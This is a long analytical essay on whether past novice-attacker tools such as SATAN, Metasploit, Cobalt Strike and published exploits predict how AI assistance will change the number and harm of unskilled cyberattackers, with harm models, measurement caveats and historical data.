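# What exploit kits and script kiddie tools predict about AI-assisted novice hackers

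## The question, the terms and how attacks are counted

"Script kiddie" is a mocking name, in use since the 1990s, for someone who attacks computers with tools that other people wrote and that they could not have written themselves. A more neutral term is "novice attacker". For three decades, programmers have supplied novices with tools by publishing software for testing security, renting out attacks as a service, or losing control of code that then spread. General-purpose AI systems now also help novices by writing code and explaining errors, and the newest attack software built on these systems can carry out an intrusion (unauthorised entry into a computer or network) after a person names the target.

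Security specialists disagree about what this will do. Some expect AI to turn many unskilled people into dangerous attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC, forecast in 2024 that it would lower the barrier to entry for novice criminals. David Geer, writing in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, cites Vakaris Noreika of the company Nord Security, who thinks novices gain more than experienced criminals because they start from nothing. (Noreika's employer sells protection against such attacks.)

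Others expect largely the same people to exploit old weaknesses faster. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined 97,895 threads from underground crime forums, dated November 2022 to December 2025. They found little sign that AI was helping unskilled members overcome the skill barrier; those members got more use out of ready-made scripts. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in November 2026 of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Horne expected this "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale.

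These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Horne was talking about which flaws attackers use, and Hughes and colleagues about who the attackers are. The number of novice attackers could rise sharply even if they all used old flaws. The forum sample also ends nine months before the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC dates from September 2026, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The real disagreement is over whether the number of people able to do serious damage will grow. Earlier tools offer evidence on that because each turned some skilled job into a product. In the security writer Bruce Schneier's terms, this separated the ability to attack from the skill.

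### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a software flaw that weakens security, such as a web form that lets one customer read another's records. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is the vendor's fix. It protects only the machines whose owners install it, so criminals can keep using a flaw for years after the patch is released.

Researchers who find a vulnerability often write a proof of concept, which is code that shows the vulnerability can be exploited. This code may work on only one version of the program, crash half the time and do nothing more than open the calculator. Weaponising it means making it reliable, attaching a harmful program and adding a simple interface, so that a user can run it without understanding it. This takes a good deal of skilled work, and much of the history of novice tools concerns who did that work and how they passed on the result.

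A novice is someone who could not have built the tools they use, since experts use ready-made tools too. Hughes and colleagues describe the "skids" of the 1990s forums as apprentices who began with other people's programs and in some cases learned the craft. Later a market developed for tools that were hard to use, and then another for help configuring them. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service, whose buyers have much less reason to learn the craft.

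Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a tool than the same attacker would achieve without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift can be zero, or negative if the tool wastes a novice's time.

### What an intrusion requires

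MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to break attacks into steps, but notes that real attackers skip some tactics, repeat others and do not always follow the listed order. The table below condenses the 14 tactics into six steps and adds a seventh, getting paid, which the catalogue leaves out.

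| Step | What the attacker has to do | Earlier tools that automated it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose | Find a target and learn what software it runs | Network scanners such as SATAN |
| 2. Prepare | Obtain exploits, harmful programs and servers | Attack frameworks such as Metasploit; rented exploit kits |
| 3. Enter | Get in through a flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee, and run code | Metasploit, for known flaws; exploit kits, for visitors to a web page |
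| 4. Hold | Stay in, avoid detection, gain more rights and keep a line of control | Attack frameworks such as Cobalt Strike, in part |
| 5. Spread | Map the network and move to the machines that matter | Self-spreading malware; otherwise mostly manual |
| 6. Act | Copy data out, or encrypt or destroy it | Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays |
| 7. Get paid | Negotiate, collect the money and launder it | Ransomware-as-a-service, in part |

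Denial-of-service attacks flood a target with traffic until it fails, so the attacker doesn't need to break in. A customer of a booter, a website that sells these attacks, types in an address and pays. This is the most complete automation on the list, though the crime it automates involves no theft.

Murray and colleagues assume that an attacker must succeed at every step in the model. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps worked. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting in, 50% of staying in, 20% of spreading and 50% of getting paid. The total chance is 0.5%. A tool that raises the chance of getting in to 80% raises the total to 4%, an eightfold gain. But if a novice has no idea how to spread through a network, the chance at that step is zero, so the total stays at zero even with the tool.

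So it matters which step a tool automates. In 2024 the NCSC forecast the uplift from AI at each stage of an attack. For novices, it expected significant uplift, from a low base, in deceiving people and stealing passwords, and none in moving through a network. If that was right, then by the multiplication above, novices would break into many more accounts without becoming much better at crippling whole organisations. The agency made that forecast before criminals had AI agents that could go from one step to the next unaided.

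### Four factors of harm

Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from a type of attack from four quantities:

$$H = A \times n \times p \times L$$

Here $A$ is the number of active attackers, $n$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $L$ is the loss per success. A tool may change any of these, and the most visible change may not be the most important. The numbers in the next table are invented.

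| Case | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Loss per success | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 20 | 1% | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tool that automates attempts | 1,000 | 200 | 0.11% | $5,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Tool that opens richer targets | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | $25,000 | $10,000,000 |

In the second row, attempts rise tenfold but harm rises by only a tenth, because the extra attempts target machines that are already patched and nearly all fail. In the third row, harm rises tenfold with no change in attempts. Someone who counted only attempts would wrongly conclude that the tool in the second row is the more dangerous one.

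Averages can also mislead when a tool brings in new people. Suppose 9,000 novices join the original 1,000 attackers, make ten attempts each, succeed once in a thousand attempts and cause a loss of $500 per success. The number of attackers has grown tenfold, while harm has risen by $45,000, or 4.5%. The average chance of success has dropped from 1% to about 0.26%, though nobody has become worse at attacking. An average would also hide a handful of novices who get hold of something destructive. It is therefore safer to calculate harm separately for novices and experts and then add the results.

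The harm a tool causes is the difference between two such sums, one with the tool and one without. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the calculation for AI, with attackers and attempts merged into a single volume $N$ for each route of attack $j$:

$$\Delta H_j = N_{\text{AI},j}\,p_{\text{AI},j}\,h_{\text{AI},j} - N_{0,j}\,p_{0,j}\,h_{0,j}$$

The $h$ stands for harm per success, and the zeros mark a world without AI assistance.

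The values in the formula are hard to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect on one kind of ransomware attack, the experts differed far more over quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than over chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a head count has no such limit. But the argument about novices depends on one of those quantities, the number of attackers. The team's nine models did not consistently show whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, and the team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures for now.

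### What the records capture

No single source measures all four factors. Attempts are the easiest to count. A honeypot, a decoy computer that records attacks on it, captures automated attacks that sweep the internet. It misses attacks aimed at a specific target, such as one hospital, and it can't measure losses because it holds nothing of value. It may also record a harmless scan as an attack.

Even good ways of measuring attacks give different results. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) compared ten data sets on denial-of-service attacks from 2019 to mid-2023, drawn from honeypots, blocks of unused internet addresses that catch stray traffic, and companies that filter attacks. In the five sets that covered attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers, counts rose in 2020 and fell in 2021, but no two sets followed the same pattern over the whole period.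 One honeypot network, AmpPot, recorded its highest peaks in late 2020, while counts at another, Hopscotch, were falling.

Antivirus programs and firewalls also count attempts, mostly ones they blocked, and only those against customers. *The Good, The Bad and The Missing* (2021), a review of the risks to small businesses, notes that data from the security company Symantec lean towards people willing and able to pay for its products. The count can rise because a vendor gains customers or improves a detection rule, even if criminals do nothing different. Vendors also have a motive to overstate the threat. Hiesgen and colleagues read 24 reports from 22 vendors and complained that some picked out figures to convince readers that attacks were growing. They point out that a 500% increase in some type of attack can be a small number of attacks. *Command & Control* (2014) raised the same worry about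 overstatement a decade earlier.

Crime reports come closer to counting successes, but most victims don't report. In a Canadian survey, *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026), half the participants at first said they had been victims of cybercrime, but 91% recognised at least one incident when shown specific examples. The overall reporting rate was 31%. Even fewer incidents become public. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3%, with disclosure biased by revenue, industry and type of incident. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) lists severe under-reporting and a focus on the United States among the known biases of the FBI's complaint centre, whose yearly totals journalists often quote.

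The rate of under-reporting probably varies over time, which can distort the trend in attacks as well as the total. A new law or a frightening news story can lead more victims to go to the police. Reporting also depends on the type of attack, because victims of ransomware know they have been attacked, while victims of data theft may not. There is also no agreed unit to count. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) gives the example of ransomware in a hospital, where the number of victims might be the number of machines the attackers broke into, machines that locked up or patients who could not get treatment.

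The best records of how many attackers there are come from the databases of illegal services, which researchers can obtain when police seize them or a rival leaks them. These databases contain customer accounts, payments and a list of the attacks each customer ordered. But one person may hold several accounts, and a service that got caught may differ from those that did not. Forum posts cover more people, but they record what members talk about, not what they do. Searching the forums for a particular topic can also make it look more common than it is. Hughes and colleagues had a language model pick out threads about coding with AI, and concluded that these threads alone would have badly misrepresented the forums. Other uses of AI were far more common in their random samples.

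Ransom payments are the most reliable financial evidence. Most gangs take cryptocurrency, whose ledgers are public, so analysts can add up the payments to a gang's known addresses, though they miss payments to addresses they don't know. A gang's income is also a poor measure of its victims' losses, because a company that refuses to pay and spends a month rebuilding its systems adds nothing to the total.

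### Who attacked, and what would have happened anyway

Hardly any of these records show how skilled the attacker was. A weaponised exploit sends the same traffic whether an expert or a teenager starts it, and experts often prefer the common tool because it is cheap and reveals little about them. Even the scales that specialists use don't measure skill directly. The one adopted by Murray and colleagues, which runs from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, grades operations rather than people, so the team has to infer the attacker from the attack. Arrests, court files and leaked chats provide better evidence, but they over-represent careless attackers, who may well also be less skilled. A security strategist told Communications of the ACM that the crime groups Lapsus$ and Killnet were successful "script kiddies", but this was a judgement about their methods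 and youth, and nobody tested what they could have built.

Attacks often rise after a tool's release, but the timing alone does not show that the tool caused the rise. Hughes and colleagues mention one study that compared reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found an increase. Such a comparison cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of other changes in the same months, such as changes in the price of cryptocurrency, the number of badly secured devices online or the number of people watching for attacks. The causation may also run the other way, since developers build tools for crimes that are already growing.

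Counting a tool's users can also overstate how many attackers it added, because of substitution. Imagine an exploit kit with 400 paying users, 300 of whom would otherwise have rented a rival's kit. The seized database would list 400 attackers, but the kit would have added at most 100. Working out how many it added requires the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the tool, which nobody can observe directly. The counterfactual is the term with the zeros in the formula above. Murray and colleagues estimate it from expert judgement and from statistics mostly from the years before criminals widely used AI. That is reasonable, but it assumes that without AI, later years would have been much the same.

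Removing a tool should be a cleaner test than releasing one, because it happens on a known day. Hiesgen and colleagues studied two police operations against booters, in December 2022 and May 2023. Attack counts dipped slightly after the first, but only some sensors recorded a dip after the second. The team could not tell whether the police had caused either dip, and the longer trend hardly changed. Stronger evidence needs a comparison group. Researchers could compare attacks on flaws that have a public exploit with attacks on similar flaws that don't, or randomly assign novices to work with or without AI. A randomized trial can measure the change in $p$ for its participants, but not $A$, the number of people who would take up attacking because the tool exists.

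## Public security tools: SATAN, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Defenders wrote many of the tools that novices later picked up. To find out whether an intruder could get into its network, a company has to try breaking in or pay someone else to try, and a program that helps with this will also help an intruder. SATAN, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike are well-known examples from three successive decades. SATAN found weaknesses, Metasploit exploited them, and Cobalt Strike kept an intruder connected afterwards.

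### SATAN and the forecasts of 1995

Dan Farmer, a security specialist in California, and Wietse Venema, a Dutch computer scientist, released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN) as a free public download on 5 April 1995. *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995), written for the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, described a pre-release version. The user typed the address of a machine or a whole network into a web browser, chose a light, normal or heavy scan, and clicked to start it. A light scan listed the machines that answered and some of the services they ran. Heavier scans connected to those services, identified the operating system and checked for known weaknesses. The user got back a list of flaws, with an explanation of each and advice on fixing it.

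SATAN helped only with choosing a target, the first step of an intrusion, and did not break into anything. As Brown (1995) pointed out in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, every flaw on its list was already public. But the information was scattered, and in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to find it.

Many specialists expected SATAN's release to be a disaster. *Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995) quoted Mike Higgins, the head of the US Defense Department's computer-security team, as saying it was "like handing a gun to a 12-year-old". Donn Parker, a security consultant, compared it to giving away rocket launchers at the local library. *Before MYTHOS, SATAN*, a 2026 essay by Pessimists Archive, reports that Parker also thought the internet was about to be "completely wrecked". Fisher was calmer but still thought the release was guaranteed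 to have a large effect on security. Even Farmer expected "serious damage to some people", but he argued that the release would force administrators to fix flaws they had been ignoring.

Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over his plan to release SATAN. The Los Angeles Times' *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired* described him as fired. Almost twenty years later, in *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), Farmer said the company had told him he could give SATAN only to its customers, turn it into a product, or drop the release, and that he refused and left.

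People downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times within a few weeks, according to Pessimists Archive, and the internet kept working. Two days after the release, Christopher Klaus, who had written a rival scanner called ISS, mocked the forecasts in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995). Klaus thought novices would struggle to use SATAN at all, because it needed several other programs and 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time. "Most hackers aren't able to run anything unless it's a no brainer script," Klaus wrote. The browser interface also made SATAN risky for criminals, who could be exposed by either running the scan from their own machine or sending the display back to it. Klaus was advertising a new version of ISS in the same message, but any reader could check these practical objections.

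Parker conceded a month after SATAN's release that the predictions had not yet come true. A year later, a network administrator in *Satan?!* (Dean, 1996) said that not much had come of the program, though it had helped with running university systems.

The nearest thing to a count of attacks comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that took reports of break-ins from around the world. *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* lists 1,334 incident reports in 1993, 2,341 in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995. Growth fell from 75% to 3% in 1995, the year SATAN was released. This doesn't clearly answer Parker, because CERT/CC had other explanations for the slowdown. New response teams were taking some of the reports, sites were dealing with repeat incidents themselves, and CERT/CC's staff had become better at merging related reports. The centre also warned that its totals did not capture how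 sophisticated intruders' toolkits were becoming, or how skilled intruders were sharing their expertise with novices. The figures rule out a flood of reported break-ins, but a moderate rise could easily be hidden in them.

CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (1995), from July, reported a large increase in attacks on NFS, a system for sharing files between computers, and said that programs to automate them had become widespread. SATAN checked for weaknesses in NFS, so it may have helped some attackers find targets, but CERT/CC did not mention it. CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:02* (1995), from September, reported that intruders were sweeping large ranges of addresses with another scanner, ISS, and had gained complete control of many systems as a result.

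A free version of ISS, Klaus's program, had been around for several years. Fisher had thought it not particularly powerful and noted that it had no user interface. The press was alarmed by SATAN's point-and-click screens, but the intruders in CERT/CC's reports were using ISS, which was smaller and plainer and needed fewer computing resources. A public scanner did lead to break-ins in 1995, but it was one that had caused much less alarm.

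### Farmer's survey of websites

Twenty months after SATAN's release, Farmer used it to find out how many prominent websites still had well-known flaws. For *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996), he scanned about 2,200 computers without asking their owners or breaking into any. Most hosted the websites of banks, newspapers and other organisations he considered important, and the rest were a roughly random sample for comparison.

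Farmer sorted the flaws into two groups in the survey's *Conclusions and Recommendations*. A machine with a "red" problem was essentially open to attack, usually by someone who could type a few commands or run a widely published program. A "yellow" problem was either less serious or a sign that the machine probably had a red problem, which would take a more intrusive test to confirm.

| Type of site | Machines | Red | Yellow | Red or yellow |
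|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 660 | 35.6% | 32.7% | 68.3% |
| Credit unions | 274 | 20.4% | 30.7% | 51.1% |
| US federal sites | 47 | 38.3% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Newspapers | 312 | 38.8% | 30.8% | 69.6% |
| Sex sites | 451 | 25.5% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
| All chosen sites | 1,734 | 31.1% | 33.9% | 64.9% |
| Random sample | 469 | 17.3% | 15.8% | 33.1% |

The prominent sites did about twice as badly as the random ones. Farmer attributed this partly to the number of services they ran, each of which could have its own flaws. He called the percentages upper limits and said the survey was not meant as a definitive statistical study. *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (Garfinkel, 1996) reported that Venema, who reviewed the data, thought the percentages were probably too low because SATAN recognised only widely known problems.

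Hardly anyone complained about being scanned. Farmer's *Testing methodology* records three e-mails from owners of the scanned machines. Some others noticed but kept quiet. One administrator wrote to Farmer, in a letter he printed in the survey's *Footnotes*, that within ten minutes of the scan the machine was refusing all connections from Farmer's domain. The administrator had stopped complaining to other sites about probes because it never did any good. If that attitude was common, CERT/CC's incident counts missed many attempts.

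The survey doesn't fit well with what either side of the 1995 argument expected. Farmer had hoped that a free scanner would shame administrators into fixing known flaws, but nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites still appeared to have them. He had not done a similar survey before the release, so things may have been even worse in 1994. Parker had expected ruin, which did not happen even though a third of these sites were open to almost anybody.

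The most likely reason is that attackers had little to gain. A bank's website in 1996 was mostly an advertisement, and Farmer stressed that nobody could steal money by breaking into one. The well-known attacks that year were vandalism. Intruders put swastikas on the Justice Department's web pages and renamed the CIA the "Central Stupidity Agency". In terms of the four factors of harm, attacks were likely to succeed, but each success caused little loss. Farmer feared this would change once money moved onto public networks.

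That also limits what we can learn about AI from SATAN, which only looked for flaws that somebody had already published, on an internet with little to steal. A Pessimists Archive essay, sponsored by the free-speech group FIRE, compares the panic of 1995 with the reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that finds software vulnerabilities, and clearly treats the earlier fear as overdone. The forecasters of 1995 were wrong about the damage, but the same forecast could be right about a stronger tool now that break-ins are profitable.

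### What Metasploit packaged

Farmer also estimated from his data that a single new bug in one version of a popular file-transfer program would have exposed another 24% of the chosen sites. SATAN could have identified the machines running that version, but the user would still have needed an exploit.

Metasploit, released at the end of 2003, is an attack framework, software that gathers exploits and intrusion tools behind one interface. Its developers separated the exploit from the payload, the code that runs once the attacker is in. A user could pick one of each from a list, name a target and start the attack without understanding either part. Similar commercial products already existed, but Metasploit was free and open source.

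Skilled people also used Metasploit to save work, which did not add to the number of attackers. Linux Magazine's 2008 column *How hacking got easy* gives an example. Years earlier, the columnist would have tried to write an exploit or traded a favour for one. By 2008 it was easier to wait a few days or weeks until somebody published one, probably as a Metasploit module.

### Who used new Metasploit exploits

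In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks in 4 Years*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) set out to measure how much hostile internet traffic came from script kiddies. A novice's attack looks the same as an expert's in network traffic, so they looked for traces of Metasploit, which they considered the tool a person without expertise would most likely use.

The data came from Leurré.com, a network of about 50 honeypot platforms in 30 countries, each monitoring three internet addresses. The project's database grouped the recorded attacks into about 150,000 "clusters". The attacking addresses in a cluster had behaved in nearly the same way towards a platform, presumably because they were running the same program.

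To learn what Metasploit's traffic looked like, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier attacked their own laboratory platform. They ran every exploit in version 2.7 with every available payload, against each combination of the three addresses. This gave them about 4,000 signatures, which included the services contacted and the number of packets sent to each address. Around 19,000 of the 150,000 clusters matched at least one signature.

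Many of those matches were false. Some exploits matched only one or two clusters, but one matched 3,287, most likely because many unrelated programs contacted the same service in a similar way. So Ramirez-Silva and Dacier used three filters to look for clusters whose activity was related to the date Metasploit published the exploit. They applied each filter to the clusters left over from the previous ones.

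| Filter | Clusters kept | When activity peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest day ever within five days of the exploit's first release | 700 | One day after |
| Busiest day ever within five days of a later Metasploit release | About 1,300 | One day before |
| First seen within two days of any release, whenever it peaked | 80 | Just after |

The first filter also required a cluster to be new around the release date, or to have at least one day near it on which attacks rose more than two standard deviations above the average for the surrounding two months. The second filter used the same rules with later dates, in case a new version of Metasploit revived interest in an old exploit. The early peak in the second filter's results came mostly from a single exploit, which nearly 230 addresses, mostly in Germany and Spain, used on one day against platforms in Luxembourg and France.

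In the 700 clusters that passed the first filter, activity began shortly before the release, peaked the day after it and had almost stopped a day after that. The attacks came from more than 70 countries. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier argued that in a large, scattered population of script kiddies, a few would notice a new exploit and tell others, attacks would increase as word spread, and they would then tail off over days or weeks. They concluded instead that the attackers were organised, watched for new releases and probably had hijacked machines ready to try them out worldwide.

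The filter would have removed most of the evidence for the other explanation. If novices heard about an exploit gradually and used it most heavily ten days after its release, their cluster would have failed the first filter, however many of them there were, because its busiest day fell outside the permitted window. A cluster of novices who used the exploit at a steady rate for a year would also have failed. Because Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had removed the slow curves, they could not treat their absence as a finding about Metasploit users in general.

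This objection undermines only part of the result, because some people really did take up new exploits at once and quickly drop them. If a cluster's busiest day fell at random within the four years, it would have about a 0.75% chance of landing in the eleven days around a given date. Roughly 140 of the 19,000 clusters would then have passed the first filter by luck, but 700 did. (The second filter tried up to seven dates for each cluster, so luck could account for several hundred of its 1,300.) The matches also bunched together on the first day after release, while lucky matches would have spread over all eleven days. Finally, the filter restricted only the timing of the peak, so activity could still have declined slowly afterwards, at least in clusters with a sharp enough peak, but it collapsed within a day or two.

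The third filter is a fairer test because it included clusters that peaked late. A big second wave of novices would have shown up, but Ramirez-Silva and Dacier again saw a burst just after the release. However, the filter counted a cluster only if someone had attacked that platform in the first few days. Each platform had only three addresses, so novices who were slow to pick up an exploit could easily have missed most platforms until weeks later.

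Honeypots are also a poor place to look for novices, because they miss attacks on chosen targets. Metasploit's graphical interface, which a beginner would probably prefer, was badly suited to attacking many machines at once, so its users would seldom have shown up in Leurré.com. The honeypots didn't count people either, so 200 attacking addresses could belong to 200 individuals or to one person with 200 hijacked machines. They also didn't measure skill, and an attack soon after a release could come from a novice, who can read the announcement as quickly as a professional can.

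Another reason for doubt is that some attacks began before the official release. Either the attackers had the exploit early, or some of the traffic came from other programs that used the same flaw. The study is good evidence that publication helped some fast attackers with wide reach. It remains unknown how many novices used Metasploit and how successful they were.

### Cobalt Strike and its pirated copies

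Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and Fortra has owned it since 2020. It is meant for "red teams", specialists who imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences. Much of its value comes after the break-in. According to Cybersecurity Dive, criminals and state-backed groups use cracked copies, which have the licence checks disabled, to keep control of victims' machines and maintain their access.

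Unlike SATAN and Metasploit, Cobalt Strike was never free to everyone, but criminals downloaded pirated and unlicensed versions from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. The attackers who hit Ireland's public health service in 2021 used one such copy. Microsoft says they controlled more than 80% of the service's IT system by the time they demanded a ransom. The service, an organisation of over 100,000 people, went offline. Microsoft also says that over two years hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices, but it doesn't say how many attempts succeeded.

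These users do not look much like novices. Piracy made the tool free, but users still had to break into a network, find the important machines and collect the ransom. Pirated copies may have helped less skilled criminals indirectly, if they worked in a group where someone else did the harder steps.

In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an American group that shares threat information among health organisations, obtained a court order against people who pirated Cobalt Strike. The order let them seize internet domains that criminals used with the tool, according to SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023). Microsoft had previously targeted the control servers of particular malware families. This time it wanted to remove illegal copies of a legitimate product, as it explained in *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*.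 The partners worked with internet providers and national response teams to find and take down the servers. Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation in late June 2024, described in Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*. In July Europol announced that the authorities had taken down nearly 600 servers linked to crime, SecurityWeek reported.

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% in the two years to March 2025. The partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains by then. The campaign probably caused much of the fall in copies, since the fall was large and followed a sustained effort against them. But Fortra has an interest in reporting good news about its own product, and the number of copies doesn't show how many attacks took place. Some criminals may have hidden their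 servers better or moved to another framework, and the remaining copies may belong to the busiest groups. Attacks could therefore have fallen sharply, or continued at about the same rate with different software.

### The dispute over publishing these tools

Both sides have always accepted that some criminals will use a published tool. Farmer said so before SATAN came out. The two sides disagree about whether criminals would have had something equally good without it, and whether defenders use the tool in time.

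Supporters of publication point out that secrecy tends to fail. The intruder Kevin Mitnick had stolen an early copy of SATAN from Farmer's computer before the release, so keeping it private would have left at least one criminal with a scanner that most administrators lacked. Cobalt Strike is stronger evidence, since charging for it did not keep it from ransomware gangs. High prices also shut out defenders with small budgets. According to a survey of security tools quoted by Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, Metasploit's commercial rivals served "wealthy users on all sides of the ethical spectrum".

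Publication can also prompt defenders to act. Before SATAN was released, Fisher's government team, CIAC, had written Courtney, a program that warned administrators when someone was scanning their systems with SATAN. In May 1995 IBM issued guidance, preserved in a CIAC bulletin, on eleven kinds of weakness in its AIX operating system that SATAN looked for. This doesn't show that IBM's customers followed the guidance, and Farmer's survey suggests that many administrators of the time did not follow such advice.

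The case against publication rests largely on speed. Fisher wrote that the safety of any system would depend on who ran SATAN on it first, and attackers have often been first. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier found people trying new Metasploit exploits within a day, far less time than most organisations need to install a patch. The two researchers did not want secrecy, but they thought people who publish modules should know they are helping well-organised criminals. CERT/CC went further in its bulletin on ISS, blaming actual break-ins on what intruders had learned from a public scanner. It did not say whether those intruders would have found the same machines by other means.

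A middle course is to release a tool only to known customers, as Silicon Graphics proposed to Farmer in 1995. Over a decade, this approach failed to stop people from copying Cobalt Strike, but it made the copies illegal, so Fortra and Microsoft could go to court over them. Nobody could do the same about a criminal's copy of Metasploit, because everyone is allowed to have one. Restriction may therefore be useful even after a leak, if the owner is willing to spend years pursuing illegal copies.

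None of these cases had a comparison group. Nobody tracked similar networks with and without SATAN, or counted the attacks that people using pirated copies of Cobalt Strike would have made with other software. Comparison is easier for individual exploits, because only some flaws ever get a Metasploit module.

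## Publishing vulnerabilities and exploit code

A person who finds a flaw in someone else's software can tell everyone, tell only the vendor, or keep quiet. The choice matters to novice attackers, who can rarely find the flaw or write the exploit themselves.

### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and deadlines

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw at once, whether or not a patch exists. People who find flaws have often done this on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with an exploit attached. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and publishing later, normally once a patch is available. A go-between such as CERT/CC may pass the report to the vendor and then write the public advisory.

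Supporters of full disclosure expected it to push vendors into fixing flaws they would otherwise ignore. They also wanted to warn users so they could take precautions even without a patch. Opponents expected it to leave users defenceless against anyone who read the mailing list. But secrecy is hard to maintain, as Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra explained in an article for LSE Business Review. The news can leak, patches take time to reach everybody, and an attacker may already have found the same flaw.

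As a compromise between secrecy and instant disclosure, the finder can tell the vendor privately but set a date for publication, so the vendor can't delay forever. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gave vendors 90 days. In 2021 it added 30 days for customers to install the patch. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) reports that a 2004 economic model by Arora, Telang and Xu showed that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was best for society, and that a well-chosen deadline would get vendors to release patches in time.

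Vendors seem to respond to pressure. Arora and colleagues also cite a 2005 study of records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database, which found that vendors released patches earlier when disclosure came early. This supports one of the main arguments for full disclosure. However, attackers can read the same announcement while customers are still installing the patch.

### Flaws, proofs of concept and weaponised exploits

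"Publishing a vulnerability" can mean publishing a description of the flaw, a proof of concept or a weaponised exploit, which leave an attacker with very different amounts of work.

| What becomes public | What an attacker still has to do | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw, in an advisory or a patch | Work out how to trigger it and write an exploit | About 60,000 flaws from 2017 to 2020 |
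| A proof of concept | Make the code reliable and add a harmful program | Exploit code of some kind for 6.5% of those flaws |
| A weaponised exploit | Choose a target and run it | Perhaps 10 to 20 new ones a month in Metasploit |

The first two figures come from Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021). Cyentia is a data-analysis firm, and Kenna sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to patch first. They counted flaws on the CVE list, the public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number. The Metasploit figure is a guess that Jay Jacobs, Cyentia's co-founder, made on a podcast hosted by Mellinger (2021), *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?*

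On the podcast, Jerry Gamblin of Kenna compared some proofs of concept to a karate demonstration that works only if you let the other person hold your arm first. The code may run only for someone who already has full control of the machine, and such a person has little need for an exploit. Jacobs's team looked through several hundred projects on GitHub, a site where anyone can post code without review, and sometimes could not tell whether a project contained an exploit. Some programs labeled as exploits only checked which version of the software a machine was running.

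Most studies blur these distinctions. Cyentia and Kenna counted both proofs of concept and weaponised exploits as "exploit code". Arora and colleagues went further and included written explanations with no code. Results about "public exploits" therefore mix material a novice could use immediately with material that would be useless to them.

Most flaws never get even a proof of concept. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) searched two common repositories for code matching 75,807 flaws from a six-year period. They found public exploits for 3,164 of the flaws, or 4.2%, so a novice who depended on other people's code had nothing to use against the great majority. For flaws that did get a public exploit, the median time to publication was two days but the mean was 91, so the slower half must have averaged at least 180 days.

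The 4.2% figure is probably too low, because programmers also post exploit code elsewhere. Jacobs estimated that Exploit-DB, a long-established archive of exploits, added 80 to 100 entries a month in early 2018 and 20 or 30 a month in 2020. Over about the same time, the number of exploits posted on GitHub rose from 10 or 20 a month to about 60.

### Attacks before and after publication

Arora and colleagues tried to measure how publishing a flaw changes the number of attacks on it. They used traffic recorded by 14 honeypots over nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the traffic for signatures, patterns that identify an attempt on a particular flaw. Because they had stored the traffic, they could also look for attacks on flaws that were still secret when it was recorded.

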